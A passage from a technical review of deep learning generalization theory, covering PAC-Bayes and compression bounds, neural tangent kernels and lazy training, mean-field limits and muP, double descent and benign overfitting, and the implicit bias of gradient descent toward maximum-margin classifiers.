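Many of these guarantees do not apply to the network people would use. Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers a network that adds fresh noise to its weights for each prediction. The theorem of Arora and colleagues covers the stand-in g, and they left it to future work to show that f behaves like g outside the training set. The 2022 image bounds cover networks that Lotfi and colleagues trained in a small random subspace, and they leave open whether the bounds are informative about networks trained in the usual way.

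Wilson gives several answers:

- Noise is unnecessary. The countable-hypothesis bound applies directly to a network with fixed weights.
- Networks trained in a subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, so the bound describes a model that is useful in practice.
- It is informative in itself that a large network fits into so few dimensions.
- The recent bounds for language models with billions of parameters are not compression bounds.

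The first answer is correct, but compression is still necessary, as the figure of 19 for the uncompressed Inception network shows. The last answer depends on Wilson's narrow definition of "compression bound," which covers only methods that move the parameters into a lower-dimensional space and so excludes rounding the weights. But the 2024 bounds for language models also use Monarch matrices and Kronecker factorizations, which replace large weight matrices with products of smaller or sparser ones. The 2024 paper's abstract describes these methods as "far less restrictive compression schemes." For large language models, the certified model now differs from the deployed one much less than it did for the early image networks, but the two are still not identical.

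### The link to uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter argue in an appendix that many PAC-Bayes bounds fail for the same reason as uniform convergence. In its original form, the PAC-Bayes theorem limits a distance between the average training error and the average test error under Q, although it is usually presented as an upper limit on test error. The theorem therefore also limits how far the training error can rise above the test error. This second limit fails in their linear example, where the classifier does well on new data but misclassifies a mirror image of its training set.

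Theorists have used two main techniques to get a guarantee for one network without noise. They either add to the bound the amount by which noise changes the network's training and test errors, or choose noise too weak to change any output by more than a fraction of the margin. Nagarajan and Kolter allow the best possible prior and Q for each network, and still find that both techniques fail on the linear example. As the true error approaches zero, the first technique gives a bound of at least about 22%, and the second gives a bound that approaches 100%. They suspect, but do not prove, that no other technique would avoid the problem.

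Their argument also limits how far the classifier can be compressed. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so the countable-hypothesis bound has a two-sided version with almost the same formula. That version must also hold on the mirror-image dataset, so its complexity term must be close to 1 for at least half of all training sets. For those training sets, no code fixed in advance can describe the classifier in fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example, the length at which the bound becomes vacuous, even though the classifier generalizes almost perfectly.

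Wilson does not discuss this result. His closest point is that compressed networks perform nearly as well as the originals, but the same is true of the linear classifier without its noise weights. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression, added noise and optimizing the bound may work on real networks because they suppress a similar component, which fits accidents of the training set and rarely affects predictions on new data. If they are right, a compression bound explains only why the simple part of a network generalizes, and theorists still have to show that the rest does little harm on new data.

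## Neural tangent kernels and other infinite-width limits

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, solved the equations of training exactly for networks with infinitely wide layers, whereas compression bounds apply to a network however training found it. In this limit a network becomes equivalent to a simpler method, kernel regression, and theorists can calculate what it learns. But its internal features stay fixed, and the best convolutional networks do better than the limit predicts. Theorists have since found another infinite-width limit in which features change, and it led to a rule for setting the learning rates of large networks.

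### Random networks as Gaussian processes

In 1994, Radford Neal studied a network with one hidden layer before any training. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

where m is the width (the number of hidden units), σ is the function each unit applies, such as ReLU, and all the weights aⱼ and wⱼ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has m random terms that partly cancel, so it grows like √m, and the factor 1/√m keeps the output at a stable size. By the central limit theorem, the output for any input approaches a bell curve as m grows. The outputs for several inputs are also jointly Gaussian, which makes the random function a Gaussian process. Its covariance is

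Σ(x, x′) = average of σ(w·x)·σ(w·x′) over random w

A function like this, which measures how similar two inputs are, is called a kernel. By 2018, two groups had extended Neal's result to deep networks by computing the covariance one layer at a time. These results describe only untrained networks, or networks where only the last layer is trained.

### Deriving the tangent kernel

The tangent kernel describes networks in which gradient descent trains every layer. The derivation takes five steps:

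1. Expand the network to first order around its starting weights θ₀: f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀). This model is linear in the weights but still a complicated function of x. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) serves as a fixed list of features, one per weight.
2. Train on half the squared error, in very small steps. The weights then follow dθ/dt = −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇f(xᵢ).
3. The output for any input x changes by its own gradient times the movement of the weights, so df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). K is the neural tangent kernel.
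4. Let H be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training examples, and u the list of outputs on them. If K stays fixed, then u(t) = y + e^(−Ht)·(u(0) − y).
5. If the outputs start at zero and H is invertible, training ends at f(x) = k(x)ᵀH⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the values K(x, xᵢ).

The last formula is kernel regression. It gives the same prediction as gradient descent in the two-weight linear example from the first section, where the training input was (2, 1) with label 5. The gradient of a linear model with respect to its weights is the input itself, so K(x, x′) = x·x′ and H = 5. For the new input (0, 1), the kernel value is 1 and the prediction is 1 · (1/5) · 5 = 1.

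Step 3 is true of any network if K is recomputed as the weights change. Steps 4 and 5 need K to stay fixed, which happens at infinite width because many tiny weight changes together can fit the labels. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is of order 1/√m. If all m weights move by about 1/√m in directions that reduce the error, the output changes by about m · (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1, enough to fit a label. The weights started at a size of about 1, so their relative movement goes to zero as m grows, and so does the change in the gradients that make up K.

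Jacot and colleagues proved this for deep, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. As the widths go to infinity one layer after another, the kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. It then stays the same throughout any finite period of training. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved a version for fully trained ReLU networks of large but finite width. Their proof requires a width polynomial in the number of training examples and other quantities, which may far exceed practical widths.

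Jacot and colleagues found that each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, but the units' combined effect stays significant. Their formula for K has a separate term for what the lower layers learn. This contradicts a 2026 forum post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which describes this limit as one in which only the last layer's weights change noticeably.

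### What the theory proved

The kernel explains why gradient descent reaches zero training error. The loss is a complicated function of the weights but a convex function of the outputs. Along each eigenvector of H, the error shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue, so training fits every label if all the eigenvalues are positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that all the eigenvalues are positive when the inputs are distinct points on a sphere and the activation function is not a polynomial. This holds whatever the labels are, which fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that networks easily memorize random labels.

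The eigenvalues also determine what a network learns first. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest at 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The network therefore learns the first component, which is nearly a constant function, about 42 times faster than the second. They suggest that early stopping helps because it ends training before the network fits the components with small eigenvalues, which tend to be noisier.

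Of all the weights that fit the data perfectly in the linearized model, gradient descent finds those closest to the starting point, at a squared distance of yᵀH⁻¹y if the outputs start at zero. Fitting a label pattern along the third MNIST component requires 59 times the squared distance needed for an equally large pattern along the first. Random labels spread over all the components, so fitting them usually takes far more movement than fitting labels that follow the leading ones. This measure depends on the labels, so the random-label argument does not rule it out.

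Simon and colleagues report that later work can accurately predict the average test error of such models for any target function, given the structure of the inputs. Such a prediction is more informative than a bound, but it applies to a real network only to the extent that the network's kernel stays fixed during training.

### Where finite networks match the kernel

Small experiments match the theory well. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 50 and 1,000 on four points of a circle, ten times each from different starting weights. Even at width 50, the learned functions varied much as the theory predicts. In another experiment, the kernel grew visibly over 200 training steps at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000.

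Kernels can be more accurate than networks when data is scarce. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared a convolutional tangent kernel with ResNet-34 on small random samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the kernel reached 36.57% accuracy and the network 33.15%. The kernel's lead shrank to about one percentage point at 640 images, and at 1,280 the network could be more accurate.

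Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks with their exact kernels on the full dataset. They left out batch normalization, data augmentation and weight decay to make the comparison fair. Some networks used global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image before the final layer.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
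|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernels were more accurate than the shallowest networks. Without pooling, adding layers raised the networks' accuracy by almost 16 percentage points but barely changed the kernels' accuracy. With pooling and at least four layers, the networks were 5 to 7 points more accurate than the kernels. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories based on the kernel probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

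Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues ran a broader comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). Their basic networks used a small learning rate and no regularization. They also tested the Gaussian-process kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer.

| Architecture | Basic network | Tangent kernel | Gaussian-process kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8% | 58.1% | 58.6% |
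| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The fully connected networks were less accurate than their kernels mainly because of randomness in their starting weights. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks raised their accuracy to about 58%, level with the kernels. The same averaging raised the accuracy of the pooling networks to about 84%, well above that of their kernels. The infinite-width theory therefore gives roughly the right accuracy for fully connected networks once the random variation is averaged out.

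Other results count more heavily against the tangent kernel as a model of practice. The Gaussian-process kernel usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel, so training the hidden layers brought no advantage in this limit. Ordinary training settings also made networks behave differently from their kernels. Weight decay pulls weights toward zero, whereas kernel regression penalizes their distance from their starting values. With weight decay and early stopping, the accuracy of one version of the convolutional network without pooling rose from 60.7% to 75.9%, while its kernel reached 66.8%. A large learning rate also breaks the match, because it pushes the network toward lower curvature, as described in the section on flat minima.

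Lee and colleagues found that the kernel also loses part of what distinguishes convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Without pooling, this weight sharing has no effect on the outputs at infinite width. When the researchers shifted the test images, a wide convolutional network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, but a narrower convolutional network with weight decay lost it much more slowly.

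Better preprocessing of the images raised the pooling kernel's accuracy to over 83%, within one or two points of the networks, so accuracy alone does not cleanly separate the two kinds of model. Computing time is a more practical limit on kernels. The full pooling kernel for CIFAR-10 typically took about 1,200 GPU-hours to compute, and the time grows with the square of the number of images.

### Lazy training comes from scaling

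Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that width is not the real reason why the features stay fixed. They called the behavior lazy training and showed that almost any model can show it if its output starts near zero and has a large enough scale. Their measure for squared error is

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

where h(w₀) is the model's output at its starting weights, y is the target, and Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. Training is lazy when κ is small, because the model can then remove its error before its gradient changes much. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the second derivative by α and the squared gradient by α², so κ falls in proportion to 1/α.

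A network of m linear units shows the effect exactly. Let f(x) = s·Σ aⱼwⱼx, where every wⱼ starts at 1 and the aⱼ start at 1 for half the units and −1 for the others. The output starts at zero, and the only training example is x = 1 with y = 1. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, half the units grow and the others shrink until the output reaches 1. Solving the equations gives:

| Width m | Output scale s | Change in the growing weights | Change in the kernel |
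|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/√m | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 1/√m | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1/m | 55% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 1/m | 55% | 41% |

Laziness here depends only on the product of the width m and the output scale s. A network with 100 units and no downscaling is as lazy as one with 10,000 units and the usual factor 1/√m. With the factor 1/m, the weights and the kernel change by the same large amount at any width. Chizat and colleagues prove that two-layer networks in general become lazy whenever m·s grows without limit.

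Lazy training makes fast convergence easy to prove, but it reduces the network to a linear method. In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer network to imitate a network with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. As they increased the starting weights, test error rose until it matched that of the linearized model. Convolutional networks for image recognition also became less accurate when trained lazily. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on difficult tasks. Arora and colleagues replied that the kernels at least do well on tasks like CIFAR-10.

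### The mean-field limit

The factor 1/m gives a different infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit, which several groups worked out for two-layer networks around 2018. The name comes from a method in physics that replaces the interactions among many particles with their average effect. The theory describes the distribution of the hidden units' weights rather than each unit separately, and this distribution changes during training according to a partial differential equation. The initial output is zero at infinite width, so the weights have to change substantially to fit the data.

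The movement of the weights during training lets the network learn features, which researchers call the rich regime. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that trains a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three, on two-dimensional inputs. When they multiply the larger network's output by 0.1, its hidden units' weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When they multiply the output by 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls.

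Networks that learn features can need fewer training examples than kernel methods. Theorists have proved this for networks in the rich regime on several problems where the target depends on only a few directions among many input dimensions. These networks need fewer examples because their first-layer weights turn toward the relevant directions, whereas a fixed kernel cannot adapt to them.

The mean-field limit shows that infinitely wide networks can learn features. The kernel limit removes feature learning as well as finite width, so the loss of either could explain why kernels did worse than networks on CIFAR-10. Arora and colleagues took this gap as a sign that finite width has benefits. Simon and colleagues describe a widely shared belief, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones and usually perform worse than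 their limits. A general benefit of finite size that researchers could not get any other way would refute it. Lee and colleagues found one architecture that worked best at an intermediate width, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis because they used a scaling that makes wider networks learn features less.

### Tensor Programs and μP

For several years, mean-field theory covered only two-layer networks. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, a series of papers developed partly from earlier work on how signals pass through random networks, extended the analysis to deep ones. The framework writes each training setting as a constant times a power of the width. For the learning rate this gives

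η = η₀ · (width)^c

The next step is to find which exponents keep training stable and nontrivial as the width goes to infinity. According to Simon and colleagues, every such choice leads either to a limit in which the features stay fixed and the tangent kernel describes training, or to one in which the features change. The standard choice for learning features is the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, which extends the mean-field scaling to every layer.

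The exponents follow from how the contributions of many weights add up. Take a network with layers of width m and the Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient:

1. Before training, each hidden unit adds up m signals multiplied by random weights. The terms partly cancel, so the total is about √m times the size of a weight. Starting weights of about 1/√m keep it near 1.
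2. Updates to the hidden weights line up with the signals, so their effects add up instead of canceling. One step changes a unit's total by about m·η. Keeping this change the same at every width requires η proportional to 1/m.
3. Training also moves the hidden signals in directions that line up with the output weights, which changes the output by about m times the size of those weights. They therefore have to start at about 1/m, and their learning rate is also proportional to 1/m.
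4. The number of inputs, such as pixels, does not grow with m, so the input layer keeps the same learning rate.

Suppose the best learning rate for the hidden layers is 0.004 at width 256. At width 4,096, μP lowers it to 0.00025, because at the original rate each step would alter the hidden units' totals 16 times as much as in the small network. An engineer can therefore search for good settings on a small model and rescale them for a large one, instead of repeating the search at full size.

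Yang and colleagues tested this prediction in 2022 by training transformers of different widths on the WikiText-2 text dataset. As the models grew wider, the best learning rate fell with standard scaling but stayed nearly constant with μP. Simon and colleagues report that settings found on small models are still close to the best for production-size models, provided both are wide enough.

The theory does not fully explain why this works so well. Its results hold as the width goes to infinity with a fixed amount of data, but real datasets are much larger than the models are wide. The rule is useful only if the best settings stabilize at modest widths. More recent studies suggest they do because those settings depend largely on a few statistics of the network that stabilize quickly as it gets wider. Researchers have also extended the approach to depth, where multiplying each layer's contribution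 by 1/depth or by 1/√depth leads to different solutions in transformers. It is not yet clear which limit matters more.

The forum post calls μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory. Its success supports the scaling analysis but does not explain generalization. μP shows how to keep feature learning steady as a network grows, but it does not predict which features the network will learn or explain why they work on new data. The post similarly says that this line of work does not address the puzzles raised by Zhang and colleagues or by Nagarajan and Kolter.

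### Current uses of the tangent kernel

The kernel is still useful where networks change little during training. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a narrower task, is close to linear in the weights. Pretraining has already built the features by then, so a theory that assumes fixed features is more plausible. Theorists also use linearized networks to study how error falls as datasets grow and to study double descent, the subject of the next section.

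Another use is data attribution, tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. In kernel regression, each prediction is a sum with one term per training example, so every example's contribution is explicit. Step 3 of the derivation extends part of this to ordinary networks. A small gradient step on example i changes the output for x by about −η·K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K computed from the current weights. A large kernel value means training on that example strongly affects the output for x. In a network that learns features, K changes during training, so its final value can misrepresent the influence of examples the network saw earlier. A full account would add up these effects over the training run.

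## Double descent and benign overfitting

The linear models that describe very wide networks also reproduce double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model grows. Belkin and colleagues named the pattern and proposed it as a way to reconcile textbook statistics with deep learning, though researchers had published the effect by 1989. The mathematics of linear regression explains the peak and shows when a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. For several methods, however, the pattern disappears under a different measure of complexity.

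### The textbook curve and the second descent

The textbook argument splits a model's squared error on new data into bias, variance and noise that no model can predict. Bias is how far the model's prediction, averaged over possible training sets, is from the truth. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. A larger model usually has less bias and more variance, so test error plotted against model size should be U-shaped.

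Belkin and colleagues extended this plot past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. Their clearest case is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training is a linear regression for the output weights. When several solutions fit exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. On 10,000 MNIST digits, test error fell and then rose in a U as they added hidden features, peaking at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U.

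They found similar curves for ordinary two-layer networks, random forests and boosted decision trees. For networks trained on 4,000 images of digits, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and class. A network of that size has only about 50 hidden units.

Their explanation is that a larger class of functions contains smoother ones that fit the same data. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled norm of the weights from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. The explanation applies only if training tends to find solutions with small norms. For networks trained with SGD, this was only a conjecture.

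### Training time and more data

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the pattern in modern networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks and five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, often after giving 5% to 20% of the images wrong labels. They also trained transformers to translate between languages. Test error tended to peak where a network was just large enough to fit its training set. Adding label noise, data augmentation or training examples made the data harder to fit and moved the peak toward larger networks.

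Double descent also happened during training. When a large ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, its test error fell, rose as it began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. For medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was better.

More data could also hurt. Some transformers did worse on new sentences after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000, because the larger dataset had shifted the peak in test error to models of their size. Some convolutional networks did no better with four times as many images.

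To unify these results, Nakkiran and colleagues define effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with near-zero average error. They conjecture that raising this number reduces test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may increase test error when the two are about equal. Unlike VC dimension, this measure depends on the labels and the length of training, so it can account for a peak that moves when either changes.

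The conjecture is still imprecise. Nakkiran and colleagues counted a training error of up to 10% as close to zero but had no principled reason for that limit, and they could not say how wide the critical range is. The peak was strongest when they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels it was often a plateau, although CIFAR-100 and the translation tasks had peaks without added noise. Stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, with one exception on CIFAR-100, and they never saw more data make performance worse when they stopped at that moment.

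### The peak in linear regression

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the curve for minimum-norm linear regression. In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let γ be the number of parameters per training example, σ² the variance of the label noise, and r² the signal strength, meaning the squared length of the true weight vector. For large datasets, the error above the noise floor approaches

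σ²·γ / (1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²·(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) if γ > 1

The term with r² is the squared bias, and the terms with σ² are variance. With r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Parameters per example | Examples, if there are 1,000 parameters | Squared bias | Variance | Error above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 909 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 |
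| 2 | 500 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.45 |

The peak comes from the variance, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. To see why, suppose there is a single training example with input x = 0.1, the true weight is 0, and noise makes the label 1. An exact fit needs a weight of 10, so the prediction for a new input x = 1 is 10 instead of 0. If we add a second feature whose value on the training example is 1, the exact fit with the smallest norm is about (0.10, 0.99), and the prediction for a new input (1, 1) is only about 1.1.

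When a model has about as many parameters as training examples, the training inputs almost always vary very little in some direction, and fitting the noise along that direction takes huge weights. Adding more features lets the model fit the noise with smaller weights, so the variance falls.

The second descent need not reach a lower error than the first, because bias grows at the same time. The minimum-norm solution is a combination of the n training inputs, so with p parameters it captures only a share n/p of the signal. With five parameters per training input, it misses four fifths of the signal. In this example, the error is 1 at γ = 0.5. Past the threshold, it falls to a minimum of 3 at γ = 2, then rises toward 4, the error from always predicting zero.

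The example also shows a limit of the small-norm explanation. According to a companion formula from Hastie and colleagues, the squared length of the learned weights falls from 3 at γ = 2 to 1.05 at γ = 5, yet the error rises. A smaller norm reduces the effect of the noise but also shrinks the signal.

Read from bottom to top, the table shows how the error of a model with 1,000 parameters changes as it gets more data. The error more than triples when the number of examples rises from 500 to 909. Preetum Nakkiran described this effect in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019).

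Whether the best model lies past the threshold depends on the data. Hastie and colleagues also studied features that are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables. Each new feature adds information about those variables, and in natural settings the error keeps falling as the model grows. When a model instead leaves out some relevant features, adding features reduces bias, and the lowest error can come after the peak.

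When features are uncorrelated, ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) with the best penalty has a lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every γ. Early stopping has a similar effect on linear models, which fits the finding that early stopping usually removes the peak in deep networks.

### When fitting noise does no harm

A low error past the threshold still leaves open how much damage the memorized noise does. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, call overfitting benign when the minimum-norm solution fits every noisy label and its error still approaches the best possible. Whether this happens depends on the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on, scaled so that λ₁ = 1. They define two ways of counting the directions that remain after the k strongest:

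r_k = (Σ λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with sums over all i > k

If m directions remain and their variances are equal, both counts are m. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as the number of examples n grows:

- r₀/n, which keeps the fit from losing the signal
- k*/n, which means there are few strong directions
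- n/R_{k*}, which means there are far more weak directions than examples

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1, and a million weak directions with variance 0.0001. The ratios are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.001. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 100, but the dot product of the weak parts of two different inputs is typically only about 0.1. Adding a hundredth of one example's weak part to the weights therefore changes the prediction for that example by about 1, enough to fit a label that is off by 1, but changes the prediction for a new input by only about 0.001. The noise weights in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier had little effect on its predictions for new inputs for the same reason.

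Uncorrelated features with equal variances do not meet the conditions, because r₀/n equals γ and cannot go to zero while there are more parameters than examples. The conditions are also delicate when the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution. If the variances fall as 1/(k^α·ln^β(k+1)), for example, overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Benign overfitting occurs more easily when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues say that their assumptions fail even for the tangent kernel, so it remains a conjecture that the result applies to deep networks.

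Later experiments suggest that overfitting is only partly benign in networks trained to an exact fit. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify overfitting by what happens to the error on a fixed task as the number of training examples grows. Overfitting is catastrophic if a classifier's error approaches the level of guessing, and tempered if it settles between that level and the lowest possible error. Overfitting is tempered, for example, in a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the task is otherwise easy, the classifier will be wrong on about 10% of new inputs, however much data it has.

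Flipping some of the labels in CIFAR-10 reduced the test accuracy of a large residual network trained to tell animals from vehicles, and this damage did not disappear as the training set grew. A smaller network trained on MNIST was benign after one pass over the data but tempered after it had fitted every label. These results are estimates from finite datasets, since no experiment can reach the limit of infinite data.

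Mallinar and colleagues derived how much error overfitting adds in kernel regression. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/k^α, with α above 1, the error above the noise floor approaches α − 1 times the noise variance. The benign case that Bartlett and colleagues found at α = 1 is therefore the boundary of a much larger range of tempered cases. Overfitting with the tangent kernels of ReLU networks is tempered, but the added error shrinks in inverse proportion to the input dimension, so the overfitting can look nearly benign on high-dimensional data.

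### Earlier discoveries and the choice of horizontal axis

Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked double descent. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that it had already been published. In 1989, F. Vallet and colleagues had shown it for minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data, plotting error against the number of examples instead of the number of parameters. Manfred Opper and colleagues analyzed it theoretically in 1990. In 2000, Robert Duin plotted error against the number of features for real data, and his curves closely resemble the ones Belkin and colleagues published in 2019. Loog and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues with extending the finding to neural networks and random forests. They also note that some methods, such as linear support vector machines, show no peak in the earlier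 experiments.

Wilson concludes that double descent "is hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon." He plots it for both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and attributes it to the soft inductive bias described in the section on PAC-Bayes bounds.

A stronger objection is that the curve depends on what researchers count as size. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reexamined the trees, boosting and linear regression of Belkin and colleagues. In each case, the way of adding parameters changed exactly where the second descent began:

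- For trees, the earlier experiment first increased the number of leaves in one tree. When the tree could grow no further, it averaged more and more full-sized trees.
- For boosting, it first added rounds of training, then averaged independent models.
- For linear regression, the number of fitted dimensions stops growing at n. Features beyond that only improve the n directions that the model uses.

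When Curth and colleagues added parameters in only one way at a time, test error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell steadily. They could move or remove the peak by switching between these ways earlier, and could create several peaks by switching repeatedly. The second descent in these models is therefore not tied to the interpolation threshold.

They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. It applies to any method whose prediction for an input x is a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by a weight sᵢ(x):

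effective parameters = n · average over inputs x of Σ sᵢ(x)²

A model that predicts by averaging the labels of the k nearest of n training examples has n/k effective parameters, so with 10,000 examples and 100 neighbors it has 100. A linear model that fits the training data exactly always has n effective parameters on the training inputs, because its prediction for each example is that example's own label. On new inputs, the number falls as the model grows past the interpolation threshold, the size at which it first fits the training data exactly. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on new inputs, the double descent curve became U-shaped.

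The measure does the same in the example from Hastie and colleagues, where it equals n times the variance in the table. Past the threshold, the error is 3.45 at n/4 effective parameters, 3 at n and 10.36 at 10n, so the curve is U-shaped. But the models with 0.5 and 2 parameters per example both have n effective parameters, and their errors are 1 and 3, so the effective parameter count alone is not enough to predict the error. Part of the measure's success also follows from its definition, because it is proportional to the variance that label noise causes, which is itself part of the error.

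Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) later applied the same measure to networks on CIFAR-10 and found that, past the threshold, the number of effective parameters again falls on new inputs but keeps rising on training inputs.

A rival measure, effective dimensionality, uses the curvature of the training loss and needs no test inputs. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reports that it tracks test error closely in linear models and deep networks once training loss is near zero. Curth and colleagues object that this kind of measure cannot explain the linear case, because it does not decrease past the threshold.

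### A phenomenon that theories have to fit

Double descent was more a phenomenon than a theory, because the curve alone does not explain why a large network generalizes. The small-norm mechanism proposed with it is incomplete even for linear regression. The effective model complexity conjecture came closest to a theory, because it uses one quantity to account for model size, training time and data. But Nakkiran and colleagues called the mechanism in deep networks an open question, and applying the conjecture requires first measuring how many examples a training procedure can fit. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) also described the double descent curve as a conjecture.

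The linear results are theorems, and nobody has refuted them. But the claim that double descent breaks with classical statistics has lost support, because the variance term in a standard regression formula produces the peak. The case against it is strongest for non-neural methods and weaker for deep networks, where the effective-parameter evidence is more limited.

Double descent is still useful for testing theories of generalization. A theory has to predict a peak in test error that moves with label noise and training time, and that usually disappears with early stopping. This rules out any theory in which test error depends only on parameter count. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that double descent mattered most for prompting researchers to reexamine basic principles. Researchers are still trying to explain it, as in *Understanding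 Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026).

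## Whether the optimizer or the parameter space favours simple functions

Several of the explanations so far assume that training ends at a simple solution, whether "simple" means small weights, a flat minimum or a short description, but they don't explain why it would. One possible reason is that gradient descent favours simple solutions. Another is that most of the weight settings that fit the data produce simple functions, so almost any training method would find one. Experiments on tiny training sets suggest that both contribute, but nobody can run the same test on a large model.

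### Gradient descent and the widest margin

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm. A linear classifier trained with the logistic loss has no such endpoint, because once it classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction affects the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear classifier can separate the two classes, this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss has no explicit term that rewards a wide margin.

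The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, and call the result xᵢ. Gradient descent then moves the weights in the direction

−∇L(w) = Σ exp(−w·xᵢ)·xᵢ

As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest w·xᵢ dominate this sum. An example whose w·xᵢ is larger by 5 contributes 1/148 as much. Late in training, nearly all the weights' movement comes from the examples closest to the boundary, and a direction built only from those examples defines the maximum-margin classifier.

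With two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 3), the equations have an exact solution. If the weights start at zero and the steps are tiny, the weights at time t are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ln(1 + 9t)/3.

| Training time | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Distance from boundary to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 2 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
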